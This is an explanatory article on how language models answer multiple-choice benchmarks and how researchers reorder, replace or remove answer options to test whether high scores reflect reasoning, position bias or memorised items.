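# Altering the answer options of multiple-choice tests to see whether language models reason

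## How language models take multiple-choice tests, and why researchers alter the options

A multiple-choice question presents a problem and a short list of possible answers, one of which is correct. Schools have used the format for about a century, and it is now also a standard way to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. A correct answer doesn't show how the test-taker arrived at it. To find out, researchers shuffle the options, add wrong ones, remove the right one or hide the question, and then compare the model's score with its score on the original test.

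### The parts of an item

Test writers call a single question with its options an *item*. The question part is the *stem*, the option that scores as correct is the *key*, and the wrong options are *distractors*. A simple item in arithmetic looks like this:

> A shop packs pencils in boxes of 12. Mia buys 6 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?
>
> A. 72  B. 57  C. 67  D. 87

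Six boxes hold 72 pencils, and taking away 15 leaves 57, so the key is B. A good distractor is the answer that a particular mistake produces. Someone who forgets the gift will pick 72, someone who adds the 15 will pick 87, and someone who loses track of the borrowed ten will pick 67.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917, and it spread to schools and college admissions once machines could mark answer sheets. Easy marking also attracts the makers of *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models. The best known, MMLU, has 15,908 four-option items in 57 subjects, and a computer can grade them all by comparing letters. In the *free-response format*, the model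 writes its own answer without seeing options, and a person or program has to judge whether an answer ending in "so fifty-seven, roughly" is correct. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) explains that multiple choice is preferred because even human graders find open answers difficult and subjective to judge.

Convenience has made multiple-choice questions far more common in tests of language models than in everyday use. Balepur and colleagues count 32% of the tasks in HELM, a broad academic test suite, as multiple-choice, and 71% of those in OpenAI's own report on GPT-4. They estimate that only about 7% of what people ask ChatGPT involves judging or comparing existing answers.

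### From probabilities to a letter

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Testers have two ways of turning these probabilities into an answer to a multiple-choice question.

In *letter-probability scoring*, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its answer, and takes the highest as the model's choice. This needs one computation per question and no interpretation of text. It always returns a letter, even when the model was about to write something else. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two such failures. If the model is about to write "I believe the answer is A", it puts most of its probability on "I", so the tester is comparing the small probabilities left for the four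 letters. If it is about to write "A possible answer could be C", it puts most of its probability on "A", and the tester records A as its choice.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter probabilities of six chat models with the answers the models wrote. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the two methods gave different answers on 51.4% of MMLU questions. The model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its letter probabilities, so using letter probabilities lowered its score by about six points. For Mixtral 8x7B, the methods gave different answers on 9.0% of questions, and the scores were nearly equal.

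The problem persists in newer models. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B prompts that quoted a multiple-choice item and asked it to forecast whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 readers would answer correctly. They scored the forecasts by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to those five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, however, the most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model was starting to answer the quoted item. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a quadrillion. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to one still produced a plausible-looking forecast, but across three Qwen3 models those forecasts were no better than chance at identifying the readers who answered correctly.

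*Written-answer scoring* lets the model write a response and then extracts the choice from it. In *Promptception* (2025), a pattern-matching rule searches for an option letter, and if it finds none, a second model matches the response to an option. Extraction can fail too. On written responses to opinion-survey questions, Wang, Ma and their co-authors found that plain string matching identified the choice correctly 55% of the time, against 99% for a classifier they had trained to do it. Still, in *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that written answers hold up better when the options change order, at least when the two ways of reading the answer disagree. A score therefore depends on both the model and how its answer is read, so comparing original and altered items means little if the reading method changes in between.

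Both methods also require the model to name the right letter, which the problem itself does not. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for this extra step in two small models by training simple classifiers on their internal activations. Right after the last option, the classifiers could identify the winning answer's position in the list. They could identify its letter only later, close to where the model's answer begins. When the researchers scrambled the letters but left the option texts in place, the early signal followed the text and the late one followed the letter. A model can therefore settle on an answer, such as 57, and still print the wrong letter for it.

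### What a chain of thought adds

A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A single pass through a language model performs a limited amount of computation, however long the problem is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains how writing lets the model work around this limit. Each partial result it writes becomes part of its input, so the next step can depend on that result. In the pencil problem, the model can write that 6 × 12 = 72 and then subtract 15 from 72.

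Much of MMLU does not require step-by-step reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that a chain of thought left accuracy on MMLU almost unchanged unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. This finding predates the widespread use of *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before every answer.

A model that sees the options can also use its chain of thought to reason about them. It may try each option in turn, or eliminate the implausible ones, without solving the problem directly. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models and compared reasoning before the options appeared with reasoning afterward. Multiple choice remained a good substitute for free response only when the models reasoned before seeing the options. A long chain of thought accompanying a correct letter is therefore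 weak evidence that the model derived the answer from the question alone.

### Shallow routes to the right letter

The simplest shortcut is recall. A model may reproduce an answer without working through the problem if the item and its answer were in its training data, which researchers call *contamination*. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for benchmark items and then tested ten models. On MMLU, the models averaged 85% on items found online and 75% on the others. Recall would produce such a gap, but items that circulate as study aids may also be easier.

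A model can do without having seen the item if the stem and the key are close associates. Nwadike and colleagues take an example from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge: Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the key is "populated areas". The link between "people" and "populated" is enough. They reserve the word reasoning for a search through intermediate steps, which this item never calls for. (Some items cannot call for it. Nobody can derive the name of a logical fallacy from its definition, so there recall is the skill under test.)

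Cues in the options can reveal the key even to someone who has not read the stem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied a Ukrainian examination for judges. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various". The law does not use that wording, so a reader who knows the code can rule out the distractor without seeing the question. Over the whole examination, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy with the stems hidden, or *options-only accuracy*, was 38.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

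Models can also have a *position habit*, a tendency to pick a certain letter or place in the list whatever it contains. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of items with the stem hidden. The correct answer was at A slightly more often than elsewhere, so the habit alone would have scored 28.7%. The model's actual score of 29.2% is therefore little evidence of legal knowledge.

Finally, a model can choose the option that looks least wrong. This usually works on an ordinary item, and models are often told to pick one of the four options, which encourages it. Researchers can see it when every option is wrong. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from mathematics items, told the models to decline if no valid option was left, and set a penalty for picking one anyway. All nine models still picked a wrong option on some items that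 they had solved every time in the original form.

### The argument for altering the options

Someone who has worked out that Mia has 57 pencils left can still answer correctly if researchers move 57 from B to D, or replace it with "none of the other answers". In the second case, 57 is missing from the list, so the new option must be right. Someone who only remembered "B", or who chose 57 because it looked plausible, will probably get at least one of these versions wrong.

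To test this, researchers score a model on the original items, change the options in a way that leaves the problem the same, and score it again. They argue that a model that worked out its answers should stay as accurate, so a drop means it got some of the original items right by a shallower method that the change defeats. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the performance of a model that truly reasons "should remain consistent", and that a decline would suggest pattern matching. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) favor an option such as "none of the other answers" because it has no connection in wording or concept with the stem, so the model cannot reach it from memory and has to reject every other option. Critics object to inferring a lack of reasoning from a drop in accuracy, mainly because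 some changes may also make an item harder.

An edit can also change the correct answer. A model that works out the answer should then change its response, while one that relies on memory may repeat the old one, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out. Deleting the key is one such edit, because the right response is then to choose none of the options, which researchers call *abstention*.

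### One item in six versions

The table shows how the pencil item might appear in the main kinds of experiment. NOTA, short for "none of the above", refers to any option meaning that all the others are wrong, however a study words it.

| Version | Options | Correct response | Shallow route it should block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. 72, B. 57, C. 67, D. 87 | B | None |
| Reordered | A. 87, B. 67, C. 72, D. 57 | D | Position habit; memory of the letter |
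| NOTA as key | A. 72, B. None of the other answers, C. 67, D. 87 | B | Recall of the key's text; association between stem and key |
| Key deleted | A. 72, B. 67, C. 87, with permission to decline | Decline | Choosing the least bad option |
| Extra distractors | A. 33, B. 72, C. 45, D. 57, E. 67, F. 87, G. 3 | D | Lucky guesses; elimination of a few weak options |
| Stem hidden | A. 72, B. 57, C. 67, D. 87 | B, by the original scoring | All routes that need the stem, which leaves cues in the options and position habit exposed |

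A model that remembers "57" can still pass the reordered item and the one with extra distractors. Making "none of the above" (NOTA) the correct answer stops that model, as well as one that picks the least bad number, but it could reward a model that tends to choose NOTA options. *VGenST-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about videos, guards against this with a companion version in which "none of these" is present but wrong. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) acknowledges that any single change controls for only some of the shortcuts, so it combines several.

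When researchers hide the stem, a model should do no better than guessing, so a score well above that is a warning sign.

### Scores and drops

The accuracy of random guessing, or *chance level*, is 1/k with k options. It is 25% for the original pencil item and about 14% for the version with seven options, so raw accuracies on the two are not comparable. A common correction is

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

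Guessing now scores 0, and answering every question correctly scores 1. An accuracy of 58% becomes 0.44 with four options and 0.53 with ten. A model that does worse than guessing scores below 0, which happens if something draws it away from the correct answers.

A fall in accuracy can be reported in percentage points or as a share of the original score, and the choice can change how two models compare. In the experiment by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, GPT-4o went from 84% on the original English MMLU items to 58% with NOTA as the key. That is an *accuracy drop* of 26 percentage points, or a relative drop of 31%. In the same experiment, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% and Llama-2-7B-Chat from 40% to 29%. Their relative drops are almost equal, at 27% and 27.5%, but in points they are 24 and 11. The two models differ further in their chance-corrected scores after the change, which were 0.53 for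 o3-mini and 0.05 for Llama, hardly better than guessing.

Papers don't always label correctly whether a drop in accuracy is relative or in percentage points. Bedi and colleagues call their drops "relative" but report them in percentage points. Their largest drop, given as 38%, is a fall from 81% to 43%, which is 38 percentage points, or a relative drop of 47%.

Calculating the relative drop in chance-corrected scores doesn't help either. Guessing has an expected score of zero, and a model can score below that, so a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 would be a 200% drop. Sánchez Salido and colleagues use the corrected score to compare performance but calculate their percentage drops from plain accuracy.

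## Changing the order of the options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is a mild change, since every option stays in the list. But researchers found in 2023 that it often changed the answers of the language models of the time.

### Letters and places

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. In their simplest experiment, they moved the correct answer to every MMLU question to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, scored 67.2% on the original test, 74.2% with the answers at C, and 60.9% with them at D. It led Llama-30B by 14 points on the original test but trailed it by three when every correct answer was at A.

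These swings could arise because a model favors the letter A itself or because it favors whichever option comes first. An ordinary item can't distinguish the two, because A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated them by shuffling the letters while leaving the option texts in place, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. A model that prefers a letter would still choose it more often after the shuffle, but a preference for a position would no longer favor any particular letter. They also removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose, so that only a preference for a position could remain.

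Bias toward certain options was measured as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across four groups of items, those with the correct answer at A, B, C and D. A model that is equally accurate wherever the correct answer appears scores zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5.5 on the original MMLU items, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Most of its bias therefore came from the letters. Its accuracy without letters was 66.7%, almost the same as on the original items.

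Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, however, still had a marked preference for certain positions after the letters were removed. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance on MMLU grew slightly, perhaps because the preferences for letters and positions had been canceling each other. The researchers also couldn't trace the letter preference to the training data in any simple way. Llama models of different sizes share their training data, so if it just contained more Cs than other answers, they should all lean toward C, and they didn't.

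Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, studied the same weakness in InstructGPT and GPT-4 on five benchmarks. Later papers give different ranges for the performance gap that the study reported. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on value questionnaires, quotes it as 13% to 75%, and *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a paper on a social-bias test, quotes it as 13% to 85%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that order matters when a model is uncertain which of its top choices is correct, because a preference for a position can then decide the answer. Zheng and colleagues objected that the study did not separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter, but the idea about uncertainty has held up well.

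The order of the options can affect a model's answers even when the correct option stays in the same position. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) kept the correct answer last and swapped the first two options, both wrong. This swap changed the answers significantly in many cases, and it shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy more than GPT-4's.

### How PriDe corrects for a letter preference

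Testers can cancel much of the letters' influence by rotating the options so that each answer text appears once under each letter, then averaging the model's probabilities for each text. With four options, this takes four runs per question. Zheng and colleagues designed a method called PriDe that needs fewer runs. It does the full rotation on a small sample of questions and uses the result to correct single runs on the rest.

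PriDe assumes that two things multiply to give the probability of a letter:

P(letter) ∝ preference for that letter × belief in the text standing there.

If an item has only two options, 57 and 72, a model might give A 80% and B 20% when 57 is at A, but 50% each when 57 is at B. PriDe takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities over the two orders, which gives √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 for A and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.32 for B. Each text appears once at each letter, so the model's preference between the texts changes both means by the same factor. The remaining ratio of two to one is the letter preference, or ⅔ for A and ⅓ for B.

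The correction then divides each answer's probability by the model's preference for its letter. In the first order, 0.8 ÷ ⅔ = 1.2 and 0.2 ÷ ⅓ = 0.6, which rescale to 67% for 57 and 33% for 72. In the second order, the same division turns the tie into 67% for 57 again, so the difference between the two original results came from the letters.

A sample of about 5% of the items is enough for a stable estimate, and their correct answers aren't needed. The method assumes that a model leans toward the same letters on every question. Zheng and colleagues found this roughly true across subjects, though accuracy fell slightly when they applied a preference estimated on one subject to a very different one. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to one of the model's original top two choices. Simpler measures helped less. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options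 were in random order didn't help, and asking it to think step by step only reduced its imbalance on MMLU from 5.5 to 4.5.

### How many answers change, and where they land

An uneven spread in the letters a model chooses doesn't show how many of its answers depend on the order of the options. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give the example of a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answers A, which is correct. It also answers A when the options are rotated so that A is electrical, solar or light. An ordinary test, which uses only one order, would have credited the model with knowing the answer.

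Yet the model's answers still showed some knowledge. In those three rotations, it gave "heat" 44%, 44% and 32% and nearly all the rest to whichever option was at A, leaving almost nothing for the other two.

The *flip rate* counts the questions on which the chosen text changes with the order, and the radiator item is one of them even though the letter never changes. Now suppose that every question appears once in each rotation. A question without a flip puts exactly one answer on each letter, because its chosen text visits each letter once. Only the flipping questions can make the letter counts uneven. Ok and colleagues show that this gives an exact identity:

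unevenness over all answers = flip rate × unevenness among the flipping questions.

Unevenness here means the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each letter. They call the last factor the *positional skew*. The table shows two invented models answering ten four-option questions in all four rotations, so each model gives 40 answers.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
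| Answers at A, B, C, D on the stable questions | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Answers at A, B, C, D on the flipping questions | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 14, 6, 6, 6 |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 16, 8, 8, 8 |
| Positional skew | 0.217 | 0.108 |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Both models pick A 40% of the time, so a bias score based on letter counts would be the same for both. But twice as many of Y's answers depend on the order of the options.

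Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate was strongly and inversely related to accuracy (rank correlation −0.95), while the skew was only weakly related to it (−0.33). Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. This was true even among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the pattern doesn't just reflect weak models flipping more. It fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suggestion, though Ok and colleagues do not call uncertainty the cause.

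The two factors also explain PriDe's effect. It reduced the skew because wavering answers no longer clustered on one letter, but those answers still wavered, so the flip rate was almost unchanged. Another method asks each question in one order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option's text. This removed about a third of the flips. Both methods made accuracy depend less on the position of the key, cutting the average gap from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with the reversal method. Without correction, 15.4% of model pairs swapped rank when the order changed. PriDe left that figure unchanged, while the reversal method lowered it to 10.6%.

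However, some of the added stability came from repeating wrong answers. The reversal method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised by 6.2 points the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every order.

### Choosing an answer and naming its letter

A model can also solve a reordered item but give the wrong letter. Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on two small models, and the results suggested that the models first choose an option and then attach its letter, a step known as *binding*. Classifiers can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, so the researchers also intervened. They ran an item and a version with the correct text or letter swapped with another, copied part of the activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the original answer came back.

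Copying the signal for the winning option just after the list had almost no effect, but copying it at the opening bracket right before the answer letter restored the original answer. The early signal therefore records a choice, which a later step turns into a letter.

The end of each option also carries a signal for whether that option is right. The researchers recovered 38% to 87% of the difference between the runs when they copied this signal between options with the same letter, but practically nothing when they copied it between options with the same text. Letters therefore seem to be mixed in with the options earlier than a strict division into two stages would suggest. The experiments used a single prompt layout without a chain of thought, so the account may not apply to models that write out their reasoning first.

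A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model reasoned badly. If a model works out that Mia has 57 pencils left, finds 57 at B, and prints C, the grader marks the item wrong even though the arithmetic was right. Asking for the text of the answer along with its letter would catch many such cases.

Wong and colleagues did not measure position habits, and they say that further work has to determine how much of these habits binding errors explain. Binding errors seem to explain much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's habit, since removing the letters removed most of the imbalance with almost no loss of accuracy. The radiator item could also be a binding error, or the model may have had no clear preference among the answers, so that the letter determined its choice.

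### Order effects in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of moving the correct answer on MMLU, with models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions for the correct answer was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding five solved examples to the prompt widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points, so the prompt can cause part of a model's position bias.

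Asking for step-by-step reasoning now helps more than it did in 2023. It reduced the gap from 15.3 to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. Li and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points and rose to 8.1 when the prompt also contained five worked examples. The gap can be far larger outside English. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's stayed below four points in all five languages. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to position with its thinking mode on than in its standard mode.

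Very small models still often change their answers when the options are reordered. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) showed two Qwen3 models each question with its options in eight orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gave different answers on 77% of the questions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 55%. Averaging over four orders raised their accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 points, so the models had some knowledge that testing with a single order missed.

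In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each model answered the questions once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and GPT-5's went from 98.8% to 98.7%.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. On a separate test of 77 questions, an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.9% after the shuffle, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Ku therefore added an equivalence test on the larger set. This test starts from the opposite assumption, that shuffling shifts accuracy by two points or more, and a model passes only if the data rule that out. Ku ran three such tests per model. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three.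 DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B passed two, Kimi K2 Thinking passed one, and the two small models passed none.

Ku also counted the questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which made up 0.5% to 6.2% for the six larger models and 25% and 30% for the small ones. The small models gained about as many questions as they lost, which Ku reads as random variation rather than a position habit. That argument is weak on its own, because a model biased toward A would also gain questions whose correct answer moved to A and lose a similar number whose correct answer moved away. Better evidence against a position habit is that no model picked any letter significantly more often than the others. When Ku asked the same questions five times, the small models gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of them, against 89% to 95% for the larger ones, so many of the small models' answers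 changed with repetition alone.

When a model samples its answers, its scores can vary between runs even if the options stay in the same order, so any shuffling experiment needs repeat runs without shuffling for comparison. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran most of their medical multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once in the original order and twice shuffled. Order affected the scores of small models most, but the scores of some leading models changed too. On M-ARC, a small and difficult test, Grok 4's highest and lowest scores were 11 points apart. When the researchers repeated the test without changing the order, the gap was 2 points. The gap fell from 5 points to 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few runs on a small test give only rough figures, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain Grok 4's 11-point gap.

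Variation between identical runs explains most of the answer changes in three newer OpenAI models. Ok and colleagues asked the models MMLU questions with the options in four orders, and asked the first order twice. GPT-6 Luna did not give the same answer in all four orders on 34% of the questions. It changed 16.8% of its answers between two runs in the same order, and 21.0% between two different orders. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 1.7% and 1.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear effect of order.

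### Does a stable answer show reasoning?

Strong models are stable partly because they make few mistakes. A question that flips produces at least one wrong answer among its k rotations, so the flip rate can't exceed k × (1 − accuracy). For a model with 97% accuracy on four-option questions, the limit is 12%. GPT-5's scores on the LSAT questions correspond to 12 mistakes before the shuffle and 13 after it, so at most 25 questions could have changed between right and wrong, and five did. When a model makes so few mistakes, the test can reveal little about any position habit it has.

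Arithmetic only partly explains why more accurate models change their answers less often. On four-option benchmarks, it places no limit on the flip rate of models with 75% accuracy or less, yet Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate still fell steeply among these models as accuracy rose.

But a model can keep its answers after a shuffle for many reasons. GPT-5 missed 12 questions on the LSAT and got ten of them wrong again after the options were shuffled. Ku's evidence that reasoning matters comes from a different experiment, in which turning off GPT-5's thinking phase lowered its accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5%. Shuffling can show that a score doesn't depend on the options' letters or positions, but a model that recognizes the correct answer from its wording will also pass. Ovcharov hid the stems of legal questions and moved the correct answer through all four positions to cancel any position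 bias. GPT-5.6 chose the letters almost evenly and scored close to 50% wherever the correct answer was, so its results held steady under reordering even though it had never seen the questions.

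## Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" in general knowledge tests

A model that recognizes the correct answer by its wording can still find it when researchers shuffle the options, but not when they replace that answer with "none of the above" (NOTA). Kadavath and colleagues studied NOTA options in language models in 2022. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) extended the experiment to more models, using parts of MMLU and of MedMCQA, a medical test. All the models except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini consistently failed to choose NOTA when it was correct. In 2025, two research groups turned the replacement into general methods for making old benchmarks harder, one in which NOTA is always correct and another in which it is wrong most of the time.

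### Replacing the correct answer every time

Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct answer to every question with "None of the other answers". They first did this with MMLU, in English and in a professional Spanish translation. They used a script to remove questions with options that would clash with the new one, such as "all of the above", which left 13,346 questions usable in both languages. The second set, UNED-Access 2024, has 1,003 Spanish questions at university entrance level in 11 subjects, with professional English translations. The models were unlikely to have seen these questions in training because nobody had published them. After filtering with the script and some manual rules, 950 questions remained for the altered version.

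The prompt contained no solved examples and asked only for the letter of the correct answer, so most of the 16 models answered without writing out any reasoning. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, were meant to be the exceptions. If they do better, it may be because they could reason before answering, and the other models might have improved if they had been able to do the same.

The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the models, with each question set in its original language.

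| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, NOTA as key | UNED-Access, original | UNED-Access, NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 89 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 84 | 69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78 | 30 | 77 | 41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 73 | 16 | 74 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 77 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 68 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored two points higher than GPT-4o on the original MMLU items but 18 points lower on the altered ones. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops probably rely on memory, and that language models "remain far from true reasoning". DeepSeek-R1-70B had an unremarkable original score on MMLU in English but the smallest relative drop, which they take as a sign that the best models on standard tests may not be the best at reasoning.

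DeepSeek-R1-70B's result is questionable. Its chance-corrected score on the elementary mathematics questions of the English MMLU rose from 0.21 to 0.64 when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, and it also rose in several other mathematical subjects. Llama-3-70B, which has no special training in reasoning, scored 0.65 on the original elementary questions. Removing the correct answer shouldn't make a model better at arithmetic, so something probably lowered DeepSeek's original score, perhaps a fault in how the researchers' software read its answers. A low original score would also make its overall drop look small.

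The results for o3-mini make more sense, and they vary enormously by subject. On the private questions in English, its chance-corrected score was 0.98 in mathematics both before and after the change. It fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in biology, from 0.85 to 0.26 in psychology, and from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then notice that it isn't there. In literature, the question may be which of several descriptions fits best, and then it is much less obvious that the best one is missing. (The psychology items also changed in another way. Almost all of them already had a NOTA option, which the researchers deleted before replacing the key, so the altered items were one option shorter.)

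It seems unlikely that o3-mini reasons in mathematics but only remembers in literature. Memory can also be enough to pass the altered version. Someone who recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and sees only Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, will choose "none of the above" without further reasoning. The replacement stops a model that looks for familiar wording from answering correctly, but not one that recalls the fact and notices that it's missing.

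### Why some models score below chance

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy of 9% is far below the chance level of 25%. With this many questions, luck could shift a random guesser's score by a point or two at most. Five other models also scored below 20% on the altered English MMLU items.

NOTA is always correct in this design, so a model's accuracy is the share of items on which it chooses NOTA. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it about one time in eleven, whereas a random guesser would choose it one time in four. The model was therefore avoiding NOTA or strongly favoring the other options. Sánchez Salido and colleagues expected this. They point out that tests often include such an option but seldom make it correct, so a model that has learned this pattern would avoid it. They also say that scores below chance suggest the models "rely almost purely on memorization".

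The first explanation weakens the second. A test-taker who never chose NOTA would score 0% even if they knew every answer, and always choosing NOTA would earn 100% with no knowledge. Avoiding an option that is rarely correct can even be sensible. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% shows a strong aversion to NOTA, but not how many of its correct answers on the original test came from memory. To find that out, researchers would also need to know how often the model chooses NOTA when NOTA is wrong, which this design doesn't measure.

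### Does the drop come from contamination?

If models had memorized the MMLU questions, replacing the correct answer should lower their scores more on MMLU than on questions they had never seen. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found this difference, with an average relative drop of 56.85% on MMLU in English and about 50% on UNED-Access in either language. Calculated from their table, the drops were about 36 percentage points on MMLU and 31 or 32 on UNED-Access.

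Only one of the two sets is public, but they also cover different subjects at different levels, and one may have more questions with a defensible second-best answer. The UNED-Access comparison is also inexact because the original score covers all 1,003 items and the altered score covers 950.

Translation offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the questions the same. MMLU first appeared in English and UNED-Access in Spanish, so memorized wording should help most in those languages, and the drops there should be larger. The researchers say that they are. Their own averages go slightly the other way in both sets:

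| Question set | Relative drop, original language | Relative drop, translation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.85% (English) | 58.43% (Spanish) |
| UNED-Access | 49.78% (Spanish) | 50.16% (English) |

These differences are also too small to support the opposite conclusion. Most of the gap on MMLU comes from DeepSeek-R1-70B, whose relative drop was 17% in English and 39% in Spanish. Without that model, the average relative drops are 59.5% in English and 59.7% in Spanish. Measured in percentage points, the MMLU drop is instead about one point larger in English.

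Some of the evidence concerns accuracy, which is a separate matter. All the models did better on the original MMLU questions in English than in Spanish. Memorization could explain this, but so could the models being better at English.

The team has since moderated its position. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), a summary of the journal version, describes the differences between the languages as minimal. It also reports that models did slightly better on the private questions than on the public ones, which the team thinks suggests that difficulty matters more than exposure. The team still takes the larger drop on MMLU as a sign of partial contamination. That is possible, but without the translation evidence, the claim rests on comparing two different exams.

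### Replacing an option at random

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025), short for "wild-card distractor", deletes one option at random and adds "None of the above" at the end of the list. With four options, it deletes the correct answer a quarter of the time, which makes "None of the above" correct. The rest of the time, the correct answer stays in the list and "None of the above" is a distractor.

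This lowers the score of a test-taker who always chooses NOTA from 100% to 25%. It also greatly reduces the penalty for avoiding NOTA, since a test-taker who knows everything but never chooses it now gets 75% instead of 0%.

Elhady and colleagues made five random variants each of MMLU, two revised versions of it and several other benchmarks. They tested 18 open models and put five solved examples in the prompt, so that the models would usually see at least one in which NOTA was correct. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, with drops ranging from 7.3 to 19.7 points.

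Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop, which changed its rank considerably. On the original tests, it scored 74.7%, close to the 76.8% of Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times larger. On the altered tests, it scored 54.9%, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 67.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also lost its lead of almost nine points over the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 55.0% on the altered tests. Larger models didn't have consistently smaller drops.

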